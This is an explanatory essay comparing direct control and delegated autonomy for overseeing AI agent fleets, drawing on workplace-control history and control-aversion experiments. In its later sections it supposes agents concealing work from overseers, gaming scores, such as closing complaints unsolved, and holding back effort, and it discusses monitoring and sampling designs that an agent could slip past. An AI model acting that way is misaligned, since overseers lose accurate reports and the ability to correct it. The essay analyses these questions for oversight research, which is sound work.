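# Direct control and delegated autonomy in overseeing AI agent workforces

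## What direct control and delegated autonomy mean for AI agents

Direct control and delegated autonomy are two ways of supervising someone else's work. Under direct control, the supervisor prescribes the steps, watches or approves each one, and penalises departures. Under delegated autonomy, the supervisor sets a purpose and some limits and leaves the method to the worker. Managers have argued for about a century over which to use with human workers. Companies now face the same choice when they hand whole jobs to AI agents, which are programs that use language models to pursue a task over many steps.

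Suppose a retailer runs 200 such agents to answer customers' messages, issue refunds and correct account records. The overseer is the small team of employees responsible for what the agents do. The 200 agents together are an agent fleet, meaning many agents that one organisation runs at once, often as copies of the same model. Unlike human clerks, who vary, copies that work from the same instruction tend to make the same mistake.

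### How an agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are pieces of software it can call, such as an order database search, a payment system or an email account. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents broadly, as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and act within an environment. *ASTELD* (2026), a classification scheme for agents, is stricter. It requires an agent to keep information between interactions, make multi-step plans, call external tools, and act without a person approving every step. Under that last condition, a system that must always ask first would hardly count as an agent. The broader definition is more useful for comparing degrees of control because it doesn't specify how much control a person keeps.

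In a single run at the retailer, a customer might write that a kettle arrived broken. The software gives the model a block of text, called the context, that contains the firm's instructions, the customer's message and a list of the available tools. The model produces a request to look up the order. The software performs the lookup and adds the result to the context, which the model uses to produce the next step. Later steps may include a request for a photograph, a check for earlier refunds, and then a call to the payment system to refund $35. The run ends with a reply to the customer and perhaps a note in the customer's file.

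*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's run into three phases. During specification, a person states the task and its constraints. During action, the agent plans and calls tools. During inspection, the person looks at the result and adjusts the instructions for next time. An overseer can put effort into any of these phases, and much of the disagreement about overseeing agents is about where that effort should go.

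### Training and deployment

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. The main training uses a mass of text and is followed by post-training. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international expert assessment, describes post-training as refining a model for specific tasks. In one common kind, a person or a program scores the model's attempts, and the procedure adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

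During deployment, when the finished model is in use, its weights normally stay fixed. Only the context changes from run to run, along with any notes that the agents or the staff have stored for later runs. If a supervisor tells one of the 200 agents that its last refund was too generous, the remark can affect that run for as long as it stays in the context. After that it has no effect unless someone copies it into the shared instructions, which all 200 agents then use in their next run. A human clerk would remember the remark, but the other 199 clerks would not hear of it. Baum and colleagues note that a manager can correct a subordinate's understanding in conversation and ask whether the subordinate sees why something matters, whereas conversation may leave an agent's underlying dispositions unchanged.

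Training and deployment can overlap. A developer may train the next version of a model on records of deployed work, so what overseers approve or reject can shape the weights of the model they use later. Anyone who claims that control changes how agents behave therefore has to specify whether it does so through the context of one run, stored notes, or training.

### Direct control and delegated autonomy

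The contrast between direct control and responsible autonomy comes from Andrew Friedman's 1977 work on how managers organise labour, as Abgeller, Bachmann and colleagues recount in *Responsible autonomy* (2022). Friedman used "direct control" to mean close supervision, monitoring and surveillance, and "responsible autonomy" to mean letting workers decide the organisation, timing and pace of their tasks. He regarded responsible autonomy as a strategy of control too. Managers kept their overall authority by getting workers to identify with the firm's competitive aims, so that they would behave responsibly "with a minimum of supervision". Paul Edwards later separated detailed control, over how people carry out the immediate task, from general control, which concerns their consent to the employer's overall aims. A manager who delegates gives up some detailed control but may keep all general control.

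Delegated autonomy, as applied to AI agents, means giving an agent a purpose and limits and letting it choose its method freely. This keeps the structure of Friedman's idea but not the psychology, since the agent does not have to identify with anyone's aims.

Delegated autonomy still requires work from the overseer, mostly before and after the agent's run. Beforehand, the overseer writes what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, which sets out rules, constraints, values, and the conditions under which the agent must hand a case to a person. Afterwards, the overseer reads the logs and revises the agenda. Ferrazzi and Smith (2026), in *Your AI agent can be a teammate*, a commentary for managers, describe similar arrangements. A firm can treat an agent as an intern, whose work a person inspects closely and corrects, or as a service provider, which receives a defined outcome, performance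 standards and escalation rules and has discretion over the rest.

### Three parts of close control

Close control of a worker usually means several things at once, which Richard Edwards divided in 1979 into direction, evaluation and discipline. *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) bases its review of workplace algorithms on his division. Direction specifies what the worker must do, in what order, in what time and how accurately. Evaluation reviews the work to correct mistakes and identify poor performers. Discipline uses punishments and rewards to secure cooperation and enforce the directions. An overseer therefore decides how much to prescribe, how much to observe, and what to punish or reward.

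Observation, prescription and sanctions can each vary independently. The retailer could log every message, database lookup and payment, yet let its agents settle complaints however they like, by refund, replacement or apology. It would then observe everything and prescribe almost nothing. Or it could write a forty-page manual that requires the agents to ask for the order number first and offer a voucher before any money, but never open a log. The rules would be strict, but nobody would know whether the agents followed them. It could also have no manual or logs and withdraw an agent's access to the payment system whenever a customer complains, controlling its agents almost entirely through sanctions.

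A sanction on an agent can be a lost permission, a shutdown, a switch to another model, or a low score if someone later trains the model on the record. Whether any of these affects an agent the way a penalty affects a person is a separate question.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, also treats some of these as separate settings. Its list of the aspects of delegation has separate entries for how finely the delegator breaks up the request, how much freedom the agent has in pursuing sub-tasks, and monitoring, which may be continuous, periodic or triggered by an event. Sanctions have no entry of their own. Separating the settings matters when reading evidence, because a study may find that "control" reduces effort or invites cheating when it has varied only the monitoring or only the penalty.

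### Checking the work and checking the result

A supervisor can observe how the worker does the job, which is called behaviour control, or what the job produces, which is called output control. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) argued that the choice depends on what the supervisor knows and can measure, and gave four cases.

In a tin-can plant, managers understand the process completely. If every worker and machine follows the right steps, the cans will be good and nobody needs to inspect them. In a fashion boutique, nobody can write down the steps that make a successful buyer, but the owner can measure each buyer's sales, margins and markdowns. The Apollo moon programme could be managed by checking either the steps or the result, since engineers could specify every step and everyone could see whether the capsule came back. Because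 a single failure would be so serious, hundreds of ground controllers watched every step anyway. Neither method works well in a corporate research laboratory, because no rulebook leads to discoveries and their value may take decades to appear. Ouchi thought such organisations rely instead on choosing people carefully and on long professional training in shared values.

The retailer's agents do more than one of these kinds of work. A refund resembles Apollo on a small scale, because the firm can list the proper steps and see the amount in its accounts. A reply to an angry customer is closer to the boutique, because it is hard to script but the firm can judge it by whether the customer buys again. An overseer can't tell from the screen whether a corrected address is right, and an error surfaces only when a parcel goes astray. The overseer learns more by checking the agent's steps, such as whether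 it confirmed the customer's identity before changing anything.

Researchers disagree about how far output control can go with AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people must supervise an agent while it runs, because reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch errors and testing before deployment cannot cover every sequence of actions. Baum and colleagues answer that continuously reviewing single actions defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing overall patterns is too coarse to stop some harms in time. They still allow intervention during the run, under conditions the overseer has set in advance.

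### What an agent can do and what it may do

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers have designed it to operate without the user's involvement. They treat this as a choice developers can make separately from the agent's capability, or how well it performs. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult someone before each action, and a weak one can work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. Autonomy is also separate from access to tools. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs all day in the background with nobody watching but can use only a calculator, so it is highly autonomous but can do almost nothing.

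In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at ExxonMobil turn the distinction into a procedure that rates an agent twice, once for what it can do and once for what the company allows. The capability rating limits the permission rating. Reviewers then lower the permission, if necessary, until the risk is acceptable, given the possible impact, who is accountable and whether anyone can undo the action. A change that a coding agent saves to a version-controlled archive is easy to reverse, unlike a command to an industrial chemical process. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the application goes back for redesign. The table lists the five permission levels, with an example of each from the retailer.

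| Level of permission | The person's part | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| A1, "hands on" | Does the job and calls the agent for single tasks | A clerk asks the agent to find an order |
| A2, "instructions on" | Decides and acts on the agent's advice | The agent recommends a refund and the clerk pays it |
| A3, "eyes on" | Supervises while the agent acts | The agent pays the refund once a clerk approves |
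| A4, "mind on" | Sets goals and constraints beforehand | The agent pays refunds by itself within a limit |
| A5, "mind off" | Sets policy | The agents run customer service under a general policy |

### One hour under each regime

Direct control of the retailer's fleet corresponds roughly to A3 and delegated autonomy to A4. The model and tools can be identical in both. If each agent handles twenty messages an hour, which is slower than the "dozens of items" that Baum and colleagues imagine for a single email assistant, the fleet handles 4,000 messages an hour. In this example, 400 of those messages lead the agents to issue a refund and 200 lead them to correct an account record.

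Under direct control, the agents follow a script in which they ask for the order number, check the date of purchase, offer a replacement, and only then propose a refund. They choose their replies from templates. A monitoring program flags any departure from the script, and the overseer suspends the agent. A person must approve every refund and correction, which makes 600 requests in the hour. At one minute each, reviewing them takes ten people who do nothing else. The customer with the broken kettle waits in that queue. A request to refund $85 on a $35 order waits there too, and a reviewer who is still reading closely can stop it before any money moves.

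Under delegated autonomy, the overseer writes a page of instructions in advance, telling agents to settle complaints fairly at reasonable cost. Agents may refund up to $100 without asking. They may not change a customer's name or bank details, and they must pass on any case that involves an injury, a legal threat or suspected fraud. Agents issue 380 of the 400 refunds themselves and pass the other 20 to a person, along with 10 of the 200 corrections. Those 30 decisions take one employee half an hour, and the same employee spends another half hour reading 30 of the automatic refunds. The kettle customer gets the money within seconds. One agent, handling a complaint about a birthday present that came late, offers free express delivery on the next order, an offer that no script included. The mistaken $85 refund also goes out at once, because it is under the limit. It has about one chance in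 thirteen of being in the employee's sample. If it isn't, the firm may find the mistake later in the accounts or may never find it.

### Where firms stand in 2026

Surveys this year show that companies are divided over the choice and sometimes change their minds. In *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls*, Plumb (2026) reported on a survey of organisations that use autonomous agents. In August, 56% of respondents said they already let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated tests, without human review, or were preparing to do so within a year. The figure was 75% in July. A different mix of respondents may explain part of such a steep fall in one month.

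In October, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* that most companies wanted autonomous IT operations, but 77% hesitated to let AI act without human approval. In a November survey of 3,600 decision-makers, covered in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026), more than half said their AI could already act on its own. At ExxonMobil, Zheng and colleagues expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3, where a person approves the agent's actions or can reverse them.

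## A century of argument over control at work

An employment contract can fix a clerk's hours and wage, but not how hard the clerk concentrates. Labour process theory, a largely Marxist line of research, starts from this problem and studies how firms turn the time they hire into work. In *The capitalist labour process*, Thompson (2010) argues that markets alone can't ensure this happens, so firms need some system of control. People have disagreed about which system firms should use since the American engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor began timing workmen in the late nineteenth century.

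### Taylor and the hidden pace of work

Taylor (1911), in *Principles of Scientific Management*, complained that most workmen deliberately did as little as they safely could, often no more than a third to a half of a proper day's work. Americans called this "soldiering". Taylor blamed it partly on a natural liking for an easy pace, made worse by paying everyone the same daily wage. He timed one energetic man who walked to and from work at three or four miles an hour. At work the man pushed a full wheelbarrow quickly, even uphill, to shorten the time he spent under load, but walked back at one mile an hour so as not to outdo a lazy neighbour. The foreman said he could keep his men from sitting down but could not make them hurry.

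The more serious part was calculated. Taylor explained that employers usually have a fixed idea of what a man in each job should earn in a day. If a man paid by the piece produces more and so earns more, the employer cuts the price per piece. After two or three cuts, the man is working harder for little or no extra money, and he resolves never to let it happen again. Workers therefore hide how fast the job can be done. Older men teach this to younger ones and pressure anyone who sets a record. Taylor deplored the deceit but thought the usual systems of management made it sensible.

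Taylor's remedy was for managers to learn what each job required. Workmen picked up their trades by watching each other, so there were perhaps forty, fifty or a hundred ways of doing each small task, and Taylor believed that careful timing would reveal the best one. Managers would plan the work, teach the method daily, and pay 30% to 100% more than similar men earned nearby. Taylor, who was promoting the system, reported that at least 50,000 American workers had come under it, that output had doubled on average, and that none had ever gone on strike. The firms changed the method, the teaching and the pay together, so nobody can tell from the results how much the close direction contributed.

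### From Hawthorne to Theory Y

The human relations school, which formed around Elton Mayo from the late 1920s, argued that Taylor had misunderstood what motivates people. Its best-known evidence came from experiments at the Hawthorne telephone-equipment works near Chicago, though researchers still dispute what the results mean. Roper, in *The changing practice and sociological study of management control*, writes that managers concluded from Mayo's work that a firm gets more by harnessing workers' discretion than by removing it. The French sociologist Crozier, in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, argued that if conduct at work depends on feelings and on relations within the group, a manager who imposes an economically rational plan such as Taylor's can't count on a predictable response.

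Alvin Gouldner's *Patterns of Industrial Bureaucracy* (1954), a study of an American gypsum plant between 1948 and 1951, described how the response could make matters worse. Burawoy (1982) retells the story in *The Written and the Repressed in Gouldner's Industrial Sociology*. Under a manager Gouldner called Old Doug, the plant had few rules and rarely enforced them, and this leniency won the workers' cooperation and loyalty. Old Doug died in 1948. His successor, Peel, brought in new rules, formal discipline and closer supervision, made it harder to move between jobs, and stopped injured men from recuperating in the sample room. Workers lost motivation and withdrew effort. Two years after Gouldner's team arrived, when another manager had already replaced Peel, the workers went on a wildcat strike, one the union had not authorised.

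Gouldner saw a loop in this. Personal orders cause friction between supervisor and worker, and an impersonal rule eases it because the supervisor can point to the rule. But the rule gives the worker no reason to care about the job, and that lack of care was why the supervisor watched closely in the first place. Crozier put more weight on Gouldner's observation that both sides used the rules to bargain, since either could agree to overlook a rule or insist on it.

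Burawoy doubts that a change of manager explains the trouble. The plant had changed managers six times in 24 years, and only the last change threatened the lenient regime. The company had also begun installing $1.5 million of new machinery just before Old Doug died. Competition had grown after the war, and higher unemployment had weakened the workers' position. Any of these could have brought on the strict rules, and the machinery alone could have caused some of the anger. A study of one plant can't separate these causes.

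Douglas McGregor of MIT turned the loop into advice for managers. He contrasted two sets of beliefs about workers in a 1957 address, which Martin summarises, and then in his book *The Human Side of Enterprise* (1960). Theory X holds that people dislike work and that managers must coerce them. Theory Y holds that people want challenge and fulfilment and will respond if managers give them room. According to *Theory X and Y*, a Talking About Organizations podcast episode on the book, McGregor objected that Theory X makes managers and workers adversaries and so worsens performance. The manager then sees the reluctance that Theory X predicts, which makes the theory hard to refute from inside a firm. Theory Y can be hard to refute for a similar reason, since a believer who sees freedom fail can conclude that workers had too little of it.

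### Resistance, bargaining and consent

Harry Braverman thought the human relations school had changed very little. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he argued that employers were still following Taylor. They separated the planning of work from its execution, which *Defending Marx and Braverman* sums up as deskilling, and left workers with simpler and cheaper jobs. He called personnel departments and industrial psychologists "the maintenance crew for the human machinery", a phrase Roper quotes.

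Critics replied that the workers in Braverman's account hardly ever fight back. Thompson adds that firms need to lower the cost of labour but don't always need to deskill workers to do so, and some move into industries that use more skill. Many firms have also tried to draw on their employees' tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people can't easily write down, and a firm that wants this knowledge can't take all the thinking out of the job.

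Andrew Friedman brought conflict between workers and managers back into the argument. As Abgeller and colleagues recount, he saw responsible autonomy as a way for managers to accommodate workers who had the power to disrupt production, above all when labour was scarce and demand for the product was high. He did not think it was the better strategy everywhere. An engineering firm with a full order book and fitters it can't easily replace would lose a lot of money in a stoppage, so it does well to leave them alone. In a slump, when there are plenty of applicants, the same firm has less to lose by supervising closely. Friedman also expected skilled, central workers to have autonomy while peripheral workers stayed under direct control. He predicted a gradual move towards responsible autonomy, but this did not happen widely.

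Friedman's bargaining reason for granting workers autonomy doesn't apply to AI agents, because copies of a model don't become scarce the way fitters do and have no union. Any case for giving agents autonomy has to rest on other reasons, such as better decisions or less work for the overseer.

Two strategies are also too few to describe what firms do. Kellogg and colleagues point out that types of control overlap in practice and that firms combine them. Abgeller and colleagues interviewed 30 British professionals who had to work from home in 2020. Many had gained discretion over their day, but their work had become more intense and spread into home life. Friedman himself called for a more general theory of managers' strategies in *Management Strategies, Market Conditions and the Labour Process* (1984), and objected to treating the organisation of work as a simple result of technology.

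In 1979, Richard Edwards offered a more detailed scheme with three types of control. Under simple control, an owner or foreman gives orders in person. Technical control builds the orders into machinery, as when an assembly line sets the pace and keeps each worker in place. Bureaucratic control puts the orders into job descriptions, written rules and promotion ladders. Kellogg and colleagues recount that workers resist each type in different ways. They have sabotaged machines and stolen time under technical control, and joked about the rules or followed them only for show under bureaucratic control.

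In the same year, Burawoy asked why factory workers worked as hard as they did. Piece-rate machinists made a game of reaching their quota, which they called "making out." Donald Roy had earlier seen the same game in a machine shop. It relieved boredom, but playing it also meant accepting its rules, so the machinists came to consent to the firm's terms without direct supervision.

Roper describes a 1992 analysis in which Stephen Barley and Gideon Kunda found that managers had alternated since the nineteenth century between favoring control by rational measures and favoring control by appeals to "hearts and minds". If opinion moves in cycles, the popularity of either approach at a given moment is poor evidence that it works.

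### Control by algorithm

Software has revived the argument because it can now do much of a supervisor's job. Kellogg and colleagues list six ways employers use it: to restrict and recommend actions, record and rate work, and replace or reward workers. Uber's system, for example, did not show drivers a passenger's destination before they accepted the ride. Compared with an assembly line or a rulebook, such a system can cover more of the job and respond immediately, and workers often can't find out how it makes decisions. They may also have no manager to appeal to.

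Platform workers have still found ways around the controls on them. Uber drivers often logged off to avoid long trips. Contractors on one online labour market asked clients to guarantee a high rating before agreeing to a job, and when problems arose they offered to work for free in exchange for a good score. As a result, the ratings meant to measure quality partly reflected how well contractors negotiated.

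### The resistance argument, premise by premise

The claim that close control provokes resistance joins four premises:

1. Workers feel close control as distrust or as a loss of power.
2. They can vary their effort without the supervisor seeing it.
3. They use that room to resist.
4. Managers respond with more control, and workers feel still more distrusted.

If all four hold, control brings about the conduct that managers introduced it to prevent.

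Workers resent some rules and welcome others. At the gypsum plant, managers and workers agreed on the safety rules together, and workers sometimes pressed supervisors to keep them, but they resented the rule against absence. Research on how employees respond to formal rules has given contradictory results, and Adler and Borys (1996), in *Two types of bureaucracy*, suggest that it mixed rules that help people master their tasks with rules that force effort out of them. Kellogg and colleagues note that Wikipedia and Linux rely heavily on algorithmic control, but that contributors experience it differently from workers on corporate platforms because it reflects values they share. The premise that control makes people feel distrusted therefore holds best for control they regard as imposed on them for somebody else's benefit.

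How much effort a worker can hold back unnoticed depends on the job and the technology. Taylor's foreman could see his men strolling but couldn't speed them up, whereas an assembly line makes a slow worker obvious. Researchers argued over this in the 1990s as call centres spread. As Roper recounts, Sue Fernie and David Metcalf compared the call centre to the panopticon, a prison design in which inmates never know whether anyone is watching and so discipline themselves. Phil Taylor and Peter Bain replied that managers were far from all-powerful and that workers would always find a way round them. "Always" is too strong, but even a system that times every call can't easily record whether the clerk tried to solve the caller's problem.

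Workers can hold back effort for reasons other than protest against control. Frederick Taylor's piece workers already chose most of their own methods. They held back because they expected a cut in the piece rate, and looser supervision would not have removed that fear. Burawoy's machinists used their freedom to play a game that kept production going. Other workers may have good reason to resist but lack the power. The gypsum miners defeated the rule against absence, but in the South African mines Burawoy describes, managers could rely on military discipline and brutal coercion because black workers had so few rights.

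Some managers tighten control when workers resist it. Kellogg and colleagues cite a case in which American airport screeners tried to avoid being seen and their managers increased surveillance. A telecommunications company responded differently when its salespeople distrusted an opaque algorithm's recommendations and only pretended to follow them, eventually firing many of the salespeople. In Friedman's account, managers may make concessions instead. Crozier points out that if failures always led to more rules, and more rules to more failures, organisations would steadily deteriorate. Most don't, so something must interrupt the loop. In Philip Selznick's 1949 study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public agency, leaders limited the damage by giving opponents a share in decisions and by spreading a common ideology.

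The full loop therefore occurs only when workers see the control as hostile and have both the opportunity and the power to resist, and managers neither bargain with them nor replace them. If any of these conditions is missing, close control may still do harm, but in a different way.

### Six mechanisms inside one claim

A company that runs AI agents also has a gap between what it buys and what it gets. The gap arises because instructions never cover every case and because models make mistakes or pursue something slightly different from what the overseer wanted. Unlike a human worker, an agent has no wage to protect and no need to save energy for after work. The claim that control provokes resistance combines several mechanisms, each of which would require different conditions to exist in an agent.

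| Mechanism | In people | What it would need in an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lost goodwill | Gypsum workers withdraw effort after the new rules | The agent can work below its best, treats control as a sign of distrust, and works worse for that reason |
| Distorted measures | Contractors trade free work for ratings | A score that shapes the agent in training, or that it pursues during a run, and a way to raise the score without doing the job |
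| Concealment | Piece workers hide how fast they can go | The agent can tell what the overseer will see, and has a goal that an honest record would obstruct |
| Group norms | Workmen press a fast colleague to slow down, as in Hawthorne's Bank Wiring Room | Agents read each other's messages or notes and adjust to what the others do, approve of or punish |
| Lost local knowledge | A rule stops a miner from adapting to conditions at the rock face | The agent learns something during the run that the rule's author did not know, and could have used it well |
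| Overloaded supervisors | A foreman has more rules to enforce than time to enforce them | Nothing in the agent, only more actions than people can read with care |

Lost goodwill and concealment require the agent to want something, or at least to behave as though it did. Measures can become distorted without any resentment, because training that rewards the retailer's agents for closing complaints quickly may strengthen a habit of closing them unsolved. Lost local knowledge and overloaded supervisors depend even less on the agent's character. A willing agent would still send the wrong part if its script forbade it to use what the customer had just explained.

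A group norm exists only if an agent would act differently had the others acted differently. Uniform behaviour is not enough. If all 200 agents refuse a certain kind of refund, they may just be copies of one model following the same instruction.

### The standard for a real analogue

An agent can look like a resentful worker for reasons unrelated to resentment. Suppose the retailer replaces its one page of instructions with a forty-page manual, and the agents' replies get worse. The manual may have filled the context with distracting text, or it may forbid the reply that would have satisfied the customer. These problems need different fixes.

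An effect in agents is a real analogue of a human one only if the mechanism producing it has parts that do the same jobs as those in the human mechanism. For lost goodwill, the agent must have some internal response to being controlled, which need not be a feeling, and that response must cause it to do less than its best.

Researchers can look for that connection by varying one factor at a time. They could give two groups of agents the same task, with instructions of the same length and tone, but make only one group wait for approval at each step, then compare the parts of the work that the approvals don't directly affect. In a second experiment, they could keep the approvals constant and vary whether the instructions sound trusting or suspicious. Models learn from human writing, in which distrusted employees often sulk, so a suspicious tone may lead a model to imitate them. If quality falls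 only with the tone, imitation is the likelier explanation, and the overseer can fix the problem by rewriting the instructions. If quality falls with the approvals, whatever the tone, the case for a real analogue is much stronger.

The effect also has to appear in the work. An agent that writes a bitter note about its manual but still issues the correct refund has not reduced its effort. Anyone who claims that harsh treatment on Monday makes an agent less helpful on Friday has to identify the stored note or round of training that carried the effect over.

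## Whether people give less when they are controlled

Control aversion is the tendency to give less effort or goodwill because you are being controlled. It can arise without a union, a workgroup or a long quarrel, so experimenters can look for it between two strangers in under an hour. Economists treat it as one form of crowding out, in which a payment, penalty or check weakens a moral or intrinsic motive. For example, more parents came late to Israeli day-care centres after the centres introduced a fine for lateness. AI agents can have a counterpart to this lost goodwill only if the effect exists in humans, and the size of the human effect also matters.

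### A game with 120 units

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, designed the experiment that most later work copies. Two people play a game once. Economists call them the principal and the agent, but "employer" and "worker" avoid confusion with AI agents. The worker starts with 120 units of experimental money and the employer with none. The worker may give the employer any number of units, and the experimenters double the gift. If the worker gives 40, both end with 80. The gift stands for effort, which benefits the employer more than it burdens the worker.

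Before the worker chooses, the employer may impose a minimum gift, which is 5, 10 or 20 units depending on the version of the game. Each worker states what they would give with and without the minimum, so researchers can compare the two answers. A purely selfish worker gives 0 without the minimum and exactly the minimum with it. A worker who would have given 30 can still give 30, since the minimum rules out only smaller gifts. If nobody minded control, imposing the minimum could only help the employer.

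| Minimum the employer could impose | Mean gift when free | Mean gift under the minimum | Loss from control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 | 1.3 |

Because the experimenters doubled each gift, an employer who imposed the minimum of 5 could expect about 24 units instead of 50. In the version with a minimum of 10, 57% of workers gave less under control, 25% gave more and the rest gave the same. Only 29% of employers imposed that minimum, so most seem to have expected workers to respond badly. The loss from a minimum of 20 could easily be due to chance. Burdin, Halliday and Landini (2018), in *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, recalculated it from the original data and got a 95% confidence interval from a gain of about 3 units to a loss of about 6.

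Most workers who reacted badly to control told Falk and Kosfeld that they saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their choice.

### When a minimum pays for itself

Whether control benefits the employer depends on the mix of workers. Suppose the employer can set a minimum of 10 units. Selfish workers give 0 when free and 10 under the minimum, while control-averse workers give 30 when free but only 10 under the minimum. The employer gains 10 units from each selfish worker and loses 20 from each averse one, so control helps only if more than two thirds of the workers are selfish. The mean gift falls from 15 to 10 if half are selfish, but rises from 6 to 10 if 80% are.

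More generally, if control-averse workers give *a* when free and only the minimum *m* under control, control benefits the employer when the share of selfish workers exceeds 1 − *m*/*a*. When *a* is 30, raising the minimum from 10 to 20 lowers that threshold from two thirds to one third, which may be why the losses from control in Falk and Kosfeld's game shrank as the minimum rose. A weak rule can offend people as much as a strict one but recovers less from those who would have given nothing, so an employer who imposes a token requirement may do worse than one who imposes a demanding requirement or none.

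Real workers are more varied than the two types. Burdin and colleagues repeated the game at the University of Massachusetts with a minimum of 10. Of the 38 workers, 14 gave about 2 units when free and 12 under control, 8 gave 25 either way, and 16 gave 36 when free but only 19 under control. The mean across all workers was 21.2 units without the minimum and 17.5 with it. With so few workers, the 95% interval for the loss ran from −0.7 to 8.2 units, so the experiment can't show whether control reduced what employers received.

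### Repeating the experiment

A first repetition, *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner and Ziegelmeyer, 2007), had already weakened the original conclusion. It also used a minimum of 10. Many workers again gave less under control, but the extra units from selfish workers made up for the loss, and most employers chose to impose the minimum.

Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, then reported four repetitions of the versions with minimums of 5 and 10, with 476 students. The average gift combines two effects, which they measured separately. The benefit of control is the extra amount that people who would have given less than the minimum have to give. The hidden cost is the amount that more generous people hold back. Hidden costs appeared in these repetitions too, but were usually too small to cancel the benefit. According to Burdin and colleagues, between 41%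 and 45% of workers in the repetitions with a minimum of 10 gave less under control, compared with 57% in Falk and Kosfeld's study. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in a database of replications, records the outcome as "mixed".

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave their students Falk and Kosfeld's original questionnaire, which describes workplace situations and asks respondents how motivated they would feel. The students' answers closely resembled those in the original study, although their behavior in the game did not. To find out why, the researchers had another 228 people play for a flat fee, so that no choice affected anyone's earnings. This time the hidden costs of control clearly outweighed its benefit.

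A plausible reason is that people lose nothing by being generous or taking offence when no money is at stake. Few workers are then selfish enough for a required minimum to make them give more. Surveys in which employees predict that monitoring would reduce their motivation are therefore weak evidence of what they would do if holding back or giving more left them worse off.

### Distrust, norms and autonomy

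Researchers have proposed several reasons why a worker might give less under a minimum:

- **Reciprocity.** The worker answers the employer's attitude. This could mean punishing an employer who shows distrust, or rewarding one who could have imposed the minimum but chose not to.
- **A signal about other people.** An employer who imposes a minimum may know that many workers are selfish. A worker who likes to do what others do then gives less, without any resentment.
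- **Loss of autonomy.** Self-determination theory, a school of psychology, holds that people need to feel that they are the cause of their own actions. Any restriction should then weaken their motivation, whoever imposes it.

Burdin and colleagues tried to separate the effect of losing autonomy from the effect of being distrusted by adding a third person, who received a fixed fee and decided whether to impose the minimum. The worker lost the same freedom as before, but the employer had shown neither trust nor distrust. If autonomy were the main reason, workers should still have given less under control, but only 2 of 53 did. The mean gift under the minimum was 18.0 when the third person imposed it, close to the 17.5 when the employer did. The gift from free workers differed much more, at 12.9 when the third person had left them free and 21.2 when the employer had.

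Burdin and colleagues concluded that workers were rewarding trust more than punishing distrust. The comparison is strong evidence against autonomy as the main explanation in this game, but the evidence for reward over punishment is weaker. The difference between the two groups of free workers was only just statistically significant (p = 0.044), and other results favour punishment.

In *State Coercion and Control Aversion*, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) ran a longer version of the game online with 721 working Germans. They expected people who had lived under East Germany's pervasive surveillance to object less to being controlled, and the results supported this. East and West Germans gave similar amounts when free, but more West Germans than East Germans gave less when controlled. The difference was significant only among people born before 1980. Only four participants, drawn by lottery,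 received any money, so the study may overstate the overall level of aversion, for the same reason as in unpaid play. That wouldn't easily explain the gap between the two groups, since both played for the same prizes. The gap suggests that people learn at least part of their reaction to control.

A minimum can also signal what the employer expects of a particular worker. Schnedler and Vadovic, in *Legitimacy of control* (2011), modelled workers who feel guilty if they disappoint an employer. A minimum of 10 suggests that the employer expects about 10, so a worker can give that much without feeling guilty. Schnedler and Vadovic predicted a smaller hidden cost if the rule did not single out one person, or if it protected something the employer already owned, and their experiments confirmed both predictions. Other experimenters have removed the hidden cost by making the minimum apply to both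 players.

Within a hierarchy, it also matters who imposes the control. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Control Aversion in Hierarchies* (De Chiara et al., 2022), workers reacted more strongly when their direct superior imposed the control than when someone further up did. For example, a shop assistant may accept a bag search that head office requires of everyone but resent one that her own manager orders for her alone.

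### Tasks that take real effort

Giving away units in a game is a rough stand-in for work. In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) had 244 workers drag sliders on a screen to their midpoints for five rounds of 90 seconds. Worker and employer each earned 12 points for every correct slider. Under control, workers earned nothing in a round unless they correctly placed at least 4, 13 or 26 sliders, depending on the version. In some pairs the employer decided whether to apply this minimum, and in others an algorithm decided, in effect by tossing a coin.

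In Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's experiment, workers placed more sliders in rounds when a human employer controlled them, contrary to their prediction that control would reduce performance. Control by the algorithm made no difference, and neither did the level of the minimum. Controlled workers did equally well under the human and the algorithm. The effect of control differed because free workers did slightly worse under a human than under the algorithm, although that difference fell just short of significance. This is the reverse of the reward for trust that Burdin and colleagues reported.

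The experiment is not a strong test of control aversion, because workers who held back also reduced their own pay. Human employers chose when to apply control, so some of the apparent gain may come from the rounds or workers they picked. When the algorithm applied control at random, which avoids that problem, control showed no effect. But in a later trust game, workers who had been controlled were less likely to send the employer any money, which the number of sliders would not show.

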